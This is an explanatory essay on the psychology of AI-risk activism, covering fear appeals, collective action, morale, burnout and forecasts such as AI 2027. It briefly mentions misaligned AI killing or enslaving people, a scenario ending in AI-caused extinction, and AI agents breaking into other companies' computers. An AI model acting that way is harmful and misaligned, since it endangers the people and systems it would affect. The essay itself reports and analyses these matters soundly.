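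Protest also differs from vaccination in who benefits. Vaccination mainly protects the person who gets it, whereas a treaty protects everyone, whether or not they campaigned for it. Suppose, generously, that 100,000 letters to politicians would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and that the treaty would remove a 10% risk of extinction. Each letter then lowers its writer's risk of death by one in a hundred million, which is hardly worth the effort on selfish grounds. But it also lowers the risk for eight billion people, which saves 80 lives on average. Concern for others could therefore be a very good reason to join a campaign, even though fear for oneself is a poor one.

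Campaigning also takes continued effort. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when a message recommended doing something once, but 0.21 when it recommended something people had to keep doing. For most of the samples, researchers measured the result on the same day people received the message. The surge in sign-ups to PauseAI UK after Coxon's warning fits this pattern. Signing up takes a minute and happens once, but few of the new supporters marched two months later.

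### Injustice, efficacy and identity

Research on protest is a better guide than research on toothbrushing, though surprisingly little of it is about fear. In 2008 the social psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from studies of why people join collective action. They tested whether people act because they think their group is suffering an injustice, because they believe the group can change things by acting together, or because they identify with the group.

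All three predicted participation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity. A correlation of 0.35 is respectable in psychology, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the differences between people. In van Zomeren's model, identity matters most because people who identify with a group are also more likely to resent how others treat it and to believe in its strength. Political identities, such as being a committed feminist, mattered more than identities such as being a woman. A larger 2021 review by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren added a fourth motive, the conviction that something is morally wrong.

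A bare forecast of extinction supplies none of these. A machine that kills everyone by accident is a disaster rather than an injustice. Extinction threatens all of humanity, so there is no particular group to identify with, whereas workers who lose their jobs to AI may already belong to a union. Campaigners can add a grievance by saying, as PauseAI does, that a few companies are taking this risk without anyone's consent. If the model is right, this complaint will probably move more people than a higher estimate of the risk. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article similarly recommended anger because, unlike guilt or depression, it directs people's attention outwards.

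Much of this evidence comes from surveys, so taking part probably accounts for some of the beliefs they record. Someone who goes to a march because a friend asked may come home feeling like a campaigner and believing that marches work.

### Climate anxiety, anger and hope

Climate change is the closest modern case of a threat to everyone that individuals can do little about. A survey published in 2021 by Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that, of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Far fewer people are activists, so worry alone is not enough to make someone campaign.

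Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied 12,246 people in 32 countries. In 24 countries, people with more climate anxiety did more for the environment in everyday life, but in only 12 did they take part in more activism. In 31, they also had worse mental wellbeing. So anxiety does not generally stop people from acting, but it leads more reliably to distress than to protest. Thea Gregersen and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,000 adults in Norway and found, as van Zomeren's model would predict, that anger was linked to activism more strongly than any other emotion they measured, and about seven times as strongly as hope.

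In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested whether a gloomy message changes people's behaviour, which surveys cannot show. They compared 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one intervention that presented the effects of climate change in the gloomiest terms. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any of the others. Participants could also do something more laborious, completing pages of tedious number puzzles to have real trees planted. None of the interventions, including the gloomy one, made people do more of this work, and several made them do less.

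Offering hope can also backfire. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave some people an optimistic report on progress in cutting carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. The optimistic report made readers more hopeful, but it also made them feel less at risk and less distressed, and they were less motivated to cut emissions than readers of the pessimistic report. People who hear good news about a problem may assume that others are already solving it. AI campaigners should therefore be more careful about saying that things are getting better than about saying that a particular meeting could change one politician's mind.

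### Benford's disarmament activists

All these studies are about how warnings affect the people who hear them, but Robert Benford's 1993 study, *You Could Be the Hundredth Monkey*, shows what can happen to the people who give them. Benford spent time among nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s, and studied how activists explained to recruits, friends and one another why they should take part. Benford and Snow later summarised the study as finding that the activists developed four "vocabularies of motive" in these conversations.

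Severity was about how terrible nuclear war would be. Helen Caldicott, the movement's best-known speaker, asked why parents should make sure their children clean their teeth "if they're not going to survive". Urgency was about how little time was left. Efficacy was the claim that ordinary people could prevent the war. Benford's title comes from a story that activists told to support this claim, in which monkeys on a Japanese island learn one by one to wash sweet potatoes. When the hundredth monkey learns, monkeys everywhere suddenly know how. The story was false, but activists could use it to suggest to each recruit that one more person might be enough. Propriety, the last vocabulary, was the claim that people had a duty to act whether or not they expected to succeed.

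Four good reasons were not better than one, because talk of severity and urgency undermined people's belief that they could make a difference. Activists who lost faith in their own influence fell back on duty, which doesn't depend on the chance of success. The arithmetic of the 100,000 letters follows the same logic, because even a tiny chance of making a difference can create a strong obligation when enough lives depend on it.

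The study supports only part of the claim it is often cited for, that alarm discourages action. The activists lost some of their belief that they could make a difference, but they kept campaigning. They were also the ones making the alarming arguments, so the study does not show how their audiences reacted. Benford observed one movement and did not run an experiment, so he could not rule out that people who already doubted their influence were drawn to the gloomiest arguments. Benford and Snow wanted more research on when activists adopt each vocabulary and how much it affects participation.

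### Whether campaigners have a remedy

A campaign needs two kinds of remedy, which the third premise treats as one. It needs a way to remove the danger, which for PauseAI is a treaty, and something a supporter can do this week. Campaigners cannot honestly promise the treaty. Even an Australian volunteer who raised his estimate of its chances puts them well below half. But campaigners have plenty of small, specific tasks to offer, and in most of the successful health experiments a task of that kind was all the audience needed.

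Whether small tasks are enough depends on whether people think they make a difference. In a 1983 study described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and worried about it more, but they also thought it was more preventable and had more faith that citizens could make the difference. People can evidently fear a war and still believe it can be prevented, although activism may have produced that belief. The belief can also fade. According to the article, the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals attracted millions of Americans in 1982 because it offered credible hope, but by 1985 many of them no longer believed in the freeze. Some found other approaches, while others stopped taking part.

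PauseAI's page on the psychology of existential risk has the imbalance that Benford noticed. Nearly all of it explains why people find the danger hard to mention, believe, understand or act on. Its author emphasises how severe the danger is, reasoning for example that a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is as important as the certain death of 80 million. The author also compares the moment when the danger sinks in to a cancer diagnosis, and admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing, adding that such stress can motivate people or paralyse them. PauseAI waits until the last few lines to tell readers that they can write a letter, join a protest, give money or become members, and that these actions "have a real impact".

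In Witte's terms, that ending is strong on self-efficacy, because writing a letter is obviously easy. It is weaker on response efficacy, because it only offers an assurance that writing will help. PauseAI could replace that assurance with an example of a letter or meeting that changed what a politician did, even slightly.

The page also treats disbelief mainly as a defence against bad news, which is surely right about some people. But Yann LeCun and many other researchers have thought about the argument and rejected it, and people who find a danger improbable aren't suppressing a fear of it. Reassuring them about what they can do will not help, because they want better evidence that the danger is real.

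The argument that alarm discourages people is therefore too strong. Frightening messages rarely make people do less. They are effective at getting attention and easy, one-off acts, but much less effective at getting months of unpaid work, for which people seem to need a grievance, the company of others and a task they believe in. PauseAI UK could find out at little expense how much the task matters for AI in particular. It could send half of the people who signed up in September a warning and the other half the same warning with an invitation to a meeting in their own town, then count how many in each group are still volunteering six months later.

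## How campaigners keep going when they expect to lose

A volunteer who is still campaigning after six months may think the movement is no more likely to succeed than one who has left does, because people can want to carry on without expecting to win.

### Morale, hope and optimism

Morale is the willingness to keep working for a cause, and optimism is the expectation that the cause will probably succeed. Philosophers have usually defined hope as wanting something and thinking it possible but not certain. In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin objects that two cancer patients could enter the same drug trial, want a cure equally badly and agree that the chance is tiny, yet only one of them might hope for it. Martin thinks the hopeful patient also treats the small chance as a good enough reason to make plans and to picture getting better. A campaigner can therefore hope for a treaty without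 being optimistic about one. They can even keep up their morale with very little hope, perhaps from a sense of duty or because their friends are also campaigning.

The founder of PauseAI Phoenix, a local group of PauseAI US in Arizona, believes it is "more likely than not that we will all die soon". They became anxious about AI in 2023 and spent about a year giving money and helping online, but knew they were holding back. One evening they broke down sobbing in the shower and decided to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they hated it. They started the group alone by handing out leaflets, which they thought would be hard to get wrong. They expected mockery, but nearly everyone was nice.

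The organiser then met Stacey Travers, a state representative, who drafted and introduced a bill on AI transparency after that single meeting. The organiser also kept contacting the office of Greg Stanton, their member of Congress. Stanton had told one town hall that the United States must beat China, but at a later one he told the organiser he was interested in supporting a global treaty. The organiser gives their own efforts most of the credit, though both politicians may have had other reasons, and the bill may not become law. The story is still strong evidence of morale, because the organiser expects to die soon and has nevertheless built a group that now meets regularly.

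The organiser calls this "playing to my outs", a phrase from card games. A player who can win only if one particular card turns up should play as though it will. This is hope in Martin's sense, since the player plans around an outcome they think unlikely.

People can also keep hoping but change what they hope for. In *Against Desperation*, Nissa Seru (2026) expects no meaningful pause and thinks that AI better than the top human experts will very probably exist within three years. She still hopes that people and AI systems can live well together, and asks people to keep their promises to the models. But this hope gives her no reason to hand out leaflets for PauseAI, since a campaign for a treaty needs people who think a treaty is at least possible.

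### The argument from bad odds

Someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely can still have good reason to work for one, because the value of the effort depends on how much it changes the odds, not on whether it will probably succeed. A patient whose illness kills nine people in ten has an excellent reason to accept a treatment that cuts this to eight in ten, even though they will probably die either way.

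Suppose there is a 5% chance of a treaty if nobody campaigns, and 10,000 volunteers would raise it to 6%. The campaign would still fail 94 times in 100, and five times there would have been a treaty anyway, so the volunteers would make the difference only once. But if a treaty would remove a 10% risk of extinction, that one percentage point would save eight million lives on average, or 800 for each volunteer.

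This reply works only if the effect is real. If the true chance is 5% with or without the campaign, the volunteers have achieved nothing, and a badly run campaign might reduce the chance to 4%. Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point in the chance of something that will happen at most once, so volunteers have to judge from indirect signs, such as whether politicians change their positions after meeting them.

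Vladimir Nesov, commenting on an essay about giving up, wrote that if nothing he does matters, then giving up doesn't matter either, so he might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. This assumes that the steps require no sacrifice, but a father who misses his children's bedtime for a hopeless campaign has lost something. Nesov seems to see this, because he distinguishes working on a cause full-time from keeping it going in the background.

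A worse problem with the reply about odds is that it can be used to justify working to the point of collapse. If each of the 10,000 volunteers gives 200 hours, every hour saves four lives on average. An evening of television then means about a dozen fewer lives saved, and sleep is almost as hard to justify.

Volunteers wear out, so working fewer hours a week can add up to more work in total. Someone who campaigns for 40 hours a week on top of a job, and quits exhausted after four months, puts in about 680 hours. Someone who does five hours a week for three years puts in 780, and by the end has enough experience to train others. So even a person who cares only about the odds of success should usually rest. But if superintelligence were only four months away, the first volunteer would have done 680 hours by then and the second about 85. How much campaigners think they can rest therefore depends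 partly on how soon they expect superintelligence.

Many philosophers think that some acts, which they call supererogatory, are good but not required. On this view, it is admirable for a volunteer to spend Saturday lobbying, but she does nothing wrong if she spends it with her family instead, and she doesn't need to show that the rest will make her a better campaigner.

### Dignity, outs and the long war

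The best-known response to bad odds within AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He published it on April Fools' Day 2022, but a colleague explained, with his approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. Yudkowsky thought humanity had almost no chance of learning to control superintelligence in time. He proposed that people aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which any of them could do.

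He also proposed a way to measure dignity. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter gathering of the rationalist community, quotes his definition: "The measuring units of dignity are over humanity's log odds of survival". The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 5% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 19. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.28, and raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.06.

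By this measure, people gain dignity for improving terrible odds, even when they will almost certainly die anyway. In the passages the speech reprints, humanity gains dignity if people heroically warn the managers of an AI project, even though the managers go ahead. Yudkowsky also hoped to discourage wishful thinking. He had noticed that people who believe they are doomed often pick one comforting assumption, reasoning that everyone is dead otherwise, and plan as though it were true. He thought such people lose touch with the real situation and so cannot take advantage of real good luck.

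Using bits to choose between projects can mislead. Suppose a campaigner thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would double the chance if it is 0.1%, and another would raise it to 55% if it is 50%. The first project gains more than three times as many bits, but the second saves 50 times as many lives in expectation. The campaigner can avoid this mistake by combining the two cases into a single probability before taking the logarithm, but someone who feels doomed may be tempted to plan only for the worst case.

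Other people objected to the mood. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to improve its log odds. But he found "dying with dignity" "demotivating and depressing", and recommended the attitude that the Phoenix organiser later adopted. Another reader said that he would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted. Yudkowsky and his critics recommend much the same behaviour but disagree about which description of it motivates people to work. The answer probably varies from person to person.

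In "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" (2015), Nate Soares argued that people should not become as grim as the state of the world seems to warrant. Grimness may help in a brief emergency, but the world's problems last for years. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, makes a similar point by asking people to imagine a dial that sets how afraid they are. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez first told him that intense fear seemed proportionate to the danger. But when she imagined the dial, she said she would turn it far down, though not to zero.

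Holly Elmore applies this advice to a campaign. She rejects "heroic responsibility", which she describes as the belief that one person must be able to fix the problem alone. If the world is destroyed, she writes, "it won't be our fault", and there may have been nothing campaigners could do. Some people keep the danger in mind at every moment and refuse to live normally because doing so feels like fighting the danger. Elmore says she has felt that impulse and calls the result a "futile psychic struggle". She wants PauseAI US to be a place where people support one another through "the long war" and enjoy their lives in the meantime.

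She also thinks that constant urgency makes people choose bad tactics. Volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and dream instead of a video that goes viral within days. They tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously, but she thinks they "mistake that urgency for seriousness". She distrusts three-year deadlines for the same reason.

One campaigner thinks people who work with AI companies should feel guilty about helping to build something dangerous, but she tells her own volunteers not to feel guilty about failing to stop it alone.

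Maxime Fournes has sometimes asked supporters for a short burst of effort rather than a long campaign. About a week after Jacob Coxon resigned, Fournes published "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", in which he described himself as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic". He asked supporters to call in favours, work overtime and spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers or joining protests. That summer, PauseAI had already told AI company staff in *Into the endgame* that there was "NO TIME LEFT", and ended the piece by thanking its volunteers for the "grounded hope" they had found together. A few days of intense work need not harm a long campaign, and September was a good time for it, but an organisation that believes there is no time left may never tell its supporters that the intense period is over.

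Gordon Seidoh Worley, an early member of the AI safety community, announced in November 2026 that he was giving up, in *Giving Up on Saving the World*. He had decided at 19, after talking to Yudkowsky online, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligence. Twenty-five years later he had suffered his fourth concussion and taken on a larger role at work. He also thought superintelligence was probably close and that the most useful work was now in policy and politics, which he had always avoided.

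Yet Worley still writes to his representatives and calls them. He thinks that large numbers of people can save the world by each doing a little, as they did by protecting the ozone layer. He has given up only on saving it "on my own", which Elmore thinks nobody should try to do. This does little harm to PauseAI's plan, which depends on politicians hearing from many ordinary constituents, few of whom will ever make AI the centre of their lives.

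### Whether action relieves anxiety

The Phoenix organiser tells every new volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety". Some respondents to Greenberg's 2026 survey agreed, and Rodriguez reports that starting concrete work had made them less anxious. The organiser, however, describes being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", though the anxiety is now about giving presentations and talking to people rather than the end of the world.

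Studies of other causes give the slogan some support. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed American students about climate change for a 2022 paper. Students with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It was no weaker among those who acted alone, for example by recycling. The survey can't show whether collective action protects against depression, since depressed people may be less likely to take part.

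Malte Klar and Tim Kasser came closer to testing cause and effect in *Some Benefits of Being an Activist* (2009). They had some students write to their college's dining service about the ethics of its food, and others write about its taste and variety. Those who wrote about ethics felt more energetic afterwards. The effect was brief and came from one easy task, so we can learn little from it about people who have lobbied for two years and expect to lose.

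### Leaflets, training and bounded tasks

Campaign groups can make action easier to start and finish. Handing out leaflets is a good first job because a shy person can do it. A volunteer can finish a small task like booking a hall within days, which is not true of preventing extinction. Da Rui and Fournes say that volunteers stay when they have "real ownership of clearly bounded work", rather than a huge problem and nothing to do about it. PauseAI's British chapter has built an online platform where people claim defined tasks that suit their skills and free time.

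The groups also run training conferences called PauseCons. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026. According to da Rui and Fournes, within weeks participants founded a Belgian branch and started a group of volunteer lawyers looking into lawsuits over government negligence.

PauseAI US held its own conference in Washington that year. Its organising director arranged for at least sixty volunteers to meet congressional staff. One local organiser described contacting his representative's office for weeks until the staff came round, and another had talked to people waiting in the queue at a music festival. A participant who works at MIRI came away impressed and found that meetings went best in pairs, with one person explaining AI and the other policy. He thought the protest outside the Capitol attracted little attention from anyone else but helped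 those there to see themselves as people who speak up, and if he is right, a march can be good for morale even when it fails to impress politicians.

A group needs more than one person's morale to keep going. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some early groups ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. The German chapter now tries to make sure each local group could continue if its leader left. It also supplies topics and activities for meetings, so organisers don't have to invent everything themselves.

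### Friendship and Freedom Summer

The best evidence that friendship matters comes from *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration campaign in Mississippi. McAdam traced 959 accepted applicants, most of them white students from the North. Of these, 720 went and 239 withdrew. The danger was obvious by then because three civil rights workers, later found murdered, had disappeared in June.

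Judging by their application forms, the people who went and the people who withdrew were equally committed. Applicants also named people they wanted the organisers to keep informed, and McAdam checked those names against the list of applicants. But those who went had more than twice as many close ties to other participants as those who withdrew.

This is probably because someone whose friends are going cannot quietly drop out, has company if they go, and sees a frightening plan as more normal. But the most determined students may already have made friends in the movement, so the ties may partly reflect a commitment that the forms did not pick up. McAdam could not test this by assigning friends at random. Other relationships can also discourage people from taking part. Da Rui and Fournes draw this lesson from a later paper by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, and mention colleagues who find the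 subject embarrassing.

The study explains why people took part for one summer, but not why they stayed active. McAdam contacted many of the applicants again about twenty years later and found that those who had gone to Mississippi were still more politically active than those who had withdrawn. They also earned less and were less likely to be married. The summer may have caused these differences, or the two groups may already have differed beforehand.

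Friendship probably matters more to people who join AI campaigns now than it did to the founders. Most of those who signed up to PauseAI UK after Coxon's resignation presumably knew no one in it. McAdam's results suggest that introducing them to other members would make them more likely to march than sending them another argument about superintelligence.

### Small gains and who deserves the credit

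In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that people facing an overwhelming social problem do better if they work on pieces small enough to finish. In his view, people who think of the problem as enormous become too agitated to think well about it. He defined a small win as a "concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Alcoholics Anonymous, for example, asks its members to stay sober today rather than for the rest of their lives. Weick also thought each small win attracts allies and makes the next one easier.

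His essay argues from examples and doesn't test its claims. Better evidence comes from Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer, who collected nearly 12,000 daily diary entries from 238 employees for *The Progress Principle* (2011). On the days when people felt best, they had usually made progress with their work, often in small ways. The employees were paid, and most of their projects had a realistic chance of success, so AI campaigners may not respond the same way.

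By December 2026 the campaigners had a fair number of gains to celebrate, including Travers's bill in Arizona. The German chapter had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes also say that the Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, a politician who helped steer the European Union's AI Act through parliament, to propose extending the act's code of practice so that it could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. Even before September, about 200 people every month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI.

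It is much harder to say what the campaigners caused. Benifei had worked on AI law for years and only made a suggestion. In a 2025 letter to Google DeepMind, the British chapter complained about broken safety commitments. An article about the letter revealed that Google DeepMind had not let the UK's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The order of events is encouraging, but the company has not said the letter changed its mind, and it may have planned to give access anyway.

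The campaigners' influence on the bigger shifts of 2026 is even less clear. In July prominent people in AI signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and NonZero Newsletter (2026) discussed with Elmore whether it asked for too little. PauseAI welcomed a letter in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked for help with a slowdown. Years of public pressure may have made such letters easier to sign, but AI agents had also just broken into other companies' computers, which would have alarmed many employees even without protests.

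PauseAI can take credit for being ready for the surge of recruits in September, but it did not cause the resignation that led them to join.

Gains like these may also fail to add up to a larger one. A treaty needs the agreement of a few powerful governments, and a hundred friendly meetings in Canberra might not bring it any nearer. Weick accepted that small wins rarely lead step by step to a goal. But a small win can still be worth having for its own sake, for instance if the Arizona bill makes companies disclose more.

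Celebrating progress may also make people relax. Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar (2005) led some dieters to feel that they had made good progress towards their ideal weight, then offered all the dieters a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar. Of the first group, 85% took the chocolate, compared with 58% of the others. Fishbach and Dhar think that people ease off when they see an achievement as progress, but carry on when they see it as proof that they care about the goal. A group could apply this by praising a volunteer for following up with an office for six weeks, rather than announcing that the treaty is closer, which nobody can check.

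### Burnout

Burnout is lasting exhaustion and loss of commitment that makes activists withdraw. Paul Gorski, who studies activism and education, has interviewed people in several American movements about it. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015), he and Cher Weixia Chen interviewed 22 activists who had burned out. They described anxiety, depression, physical illness and losing faith that their work was worth doing. Many came from groups that admired self-sacrifice and saw rest as a lack of commitment. Hardly any had received advice about burnout from a more experienced activist.

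In later interviews with racial justice and animal rights activists, Gorski and his colleagues found that infighting and mistreatment by fellow activists, as well as hostility from opponents, wore people down. This should worry AI campaigners, given the public quarrel between PauseAI and PauseAI US. But Gorski interviewed only people who had burned out, so he cannot say how common burnout is or whether activists who lasted had faced the same conditions.

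Greenberg's survey is the closest thing to a count for people working on AI risk. Clearer Thinking publicly invited people to answer an anonymous questionnaire if they worked, or had once worked, on problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

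Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But the typical respondent reported six psychological difficulties, 52% said these at least moderately harmed their work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common difficulty was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, followed by impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety at 54%. Rodriguez lists rarer ones, including hopelessness or depression at 29% and fear of death at 22%.

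These answers suggest that people in such work suffer more often because they can't stop working than because they expect to lose. One respondent wrote that because the need is practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Another described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that they see the same cycle.

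The percentages are not very reliable. People who struggle are more likely to answer a questionnaire about struggling, and people who left years ago are less likely to see it. The sample also mixed several causes and did not target street campaigners. One reader pointed out that young academics have similar complaints, and suspected that short contracts and competition for status explain more of the distress than fear of the end of the world does. Another replied that academia is known to be bad for mental health, so the similarity is still worrying. Greenberg could help settle this by giving the same questionnaire to people in equally competitive jobs where no lives are at stake.

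He recommends reading a few trusted sources instead of checking for AI news all day, because most of what people find only reminds them of a danger they already knew about. He also advises them to rely less on guilt, which he calls "dirty fuel" because it often gets work out of people but is very hard on them psychologically. The advice sounds sensible, though it comes mostly from his general work on self-improvement, and he was promoting a new book when he gave it. Survey respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name them among the things that helped most.

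Many randomised trials show that therapy relieves anxiety and depression in the general population, which is much stronger evidence than the survey provides. Therapy may need some adjustment for campaigners. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh up the evidence for their fears, but Greenberg warns that this does little for someone who has already studied the evidence for AI risk and finds it convincing.

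The evidence that meditation keeps activists going is weaker. Gorski interviewed 14 education activists who practised mindfulness. They said it had eased their burnout, but people it didn't help would probably have given it up and so not been interviewed. Fournes discusses burnout and meditation retreats in The AI Risk Network's *Can't We Just Pause AI?*, an interview about the movement's future. Twenty people took part in PauseAI's *Heaven, Hell, and Mechanics*, an online session on staying well and functional. Joanna Macy's workshops gave antinuclear activists a similar chance to talk about despair. Even if meditation itself does little, leaders who talk openly about burnout give their members a kind of support that Gorski's activists mostly lacked.

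The Phoenix organiser tells volunteers in an acute crisis to put getting well first, because others will continue the work while they recover. This is good advice if the group has other people who can take over. In 2010, Wendy Awa and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of burnout programmes, most of them for paid staff. Programmes that only taught individuals to cope usually helped for six months or less, while those that also changed how the organisation worked could help for a year or more. Training a second person to run meetings may therefore protect a tired leader better than sending the leader on a retreat.

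## What dated forecasts do to a movement

The dates that forecasters publish affect how much campaigners rest, how they recruit and plan, and what the public thinks of them if a date passes without the predicted event.

Predictions about AI differ in what would prove them wrong. A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain date. Wennerberg quotes one from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or by causing something like a major war. If nothing of the kind happens by November 2027, that won't prove Shlegeris wrong, because he gave that outcome about an 80% chance.

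A conditional warning says what will happen if somebody does something. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is one, and only a superintelligence that left people alive could refute it. A prophecy says unconditionally that an event will happen on a given day. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife, told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and she was proved wrong when no flood came that day.

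Probability forecasts are hard to campaign with. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris's dry qualifications obscured the danger. Stop AI's posters, by contrast, say outright that AI will kill everyone. But when campaigners leave out the qualifications, a forecast starts to sound like a prophecy.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a detailed story about the next few years. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing and AI kills everyone by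 mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, which is different from thinking it would probably arrive by then. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect to wait until the 2030s. The group explained in a footnote that their median dates were somewhat later, and added a more prominent note in November 2025. But many people remembered only the year in the title, AI 2027.

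At first the revisions moved the date back. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new forecast of superintelligence in 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%.

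By April the forecasts were getting shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

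The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

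All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The update depends heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people are overreacting. But unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. Critics were premature in treating the January revision as the end of short timelines.

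### How a near date recruits and exhausts people

A near date gives people a reason to act now. Laiba Rehman, for example, would probably have finished her degree before volunteering if she had expected extinction in 2045 rather than within two years.

Near dates also get more attention. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that AI 2027 had its own website, animated graphics and a YouTube video. Another said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He expected the public to conclude that AI safety people had confidently predicted something sooner, and to hold it against them later.

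Valentine, who wrote the essay, thinks prolonged alarm also wears people out. He says it makes sense to frighten everyone into acting when their house is on fire. But if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades and there is no quick way out, frightening them leaves them in the same danger, only tired and scared as well.

Not everyone can stay alarmed for long. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* is a first-person account of moving between a world with only a few years left and an ordinary one where "it's ok to let the odd day slip idly by". The writer can stand the first for minutes or hours before drifting back to the second, and regards this as denial.

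Holly Elmore suspects that many people repeat "three years" as a mantra, telling themselves "I only have to do this for 3 years" because by then they will have either won or died. Someone who believes this can put off rest and friendships because they aren't planning for a fourth year. Elmore fears that some get so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying. She also blames this kind of urgency for volunteers' preference for quick projects. Her own strategy takes three to six years, though she expects it to bring some benefits along the way.

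One objection to a long plan is that it is useless if superintelligence arrives before it is finished. A reader asked Elmore if she thought nobody should work on the shortest timelines. Elmore questioned whether the people who talked about those timelines were really working or just panicking. She added that if nothing they could do was likely to succeed within three years, they should do things that take longer.

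Elmore's answer is right if the quick projects are hopeless, but otherwise the choice depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before a five-year project is finished, and that the project would then achieve nothing. The project is still the better choice if, when finished in time, it would do more than twice as much good as the best quick one. At 90%, it would have to do more than ten times as much. The November update therefore weakens her case for long projects, but not her case against burnout.

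Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Lobbying a member of Congress does fairly well by this standard. A meeting may change the member's position within months, and the relationship is still useful if the campaign lasts ten years.

Balance is harder to keep across a whole movement. One commenter on Valentine's essay quoted an argument that if every donor pays only for projects that help within ten years, a project that would help in thirty gets nothing. This can happen even when the donors are right that the next ten years matter most.

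### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine proposes that his community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". He compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a certain level. Investors place such orders in advance because they find it hard to admit a loss when it happens.

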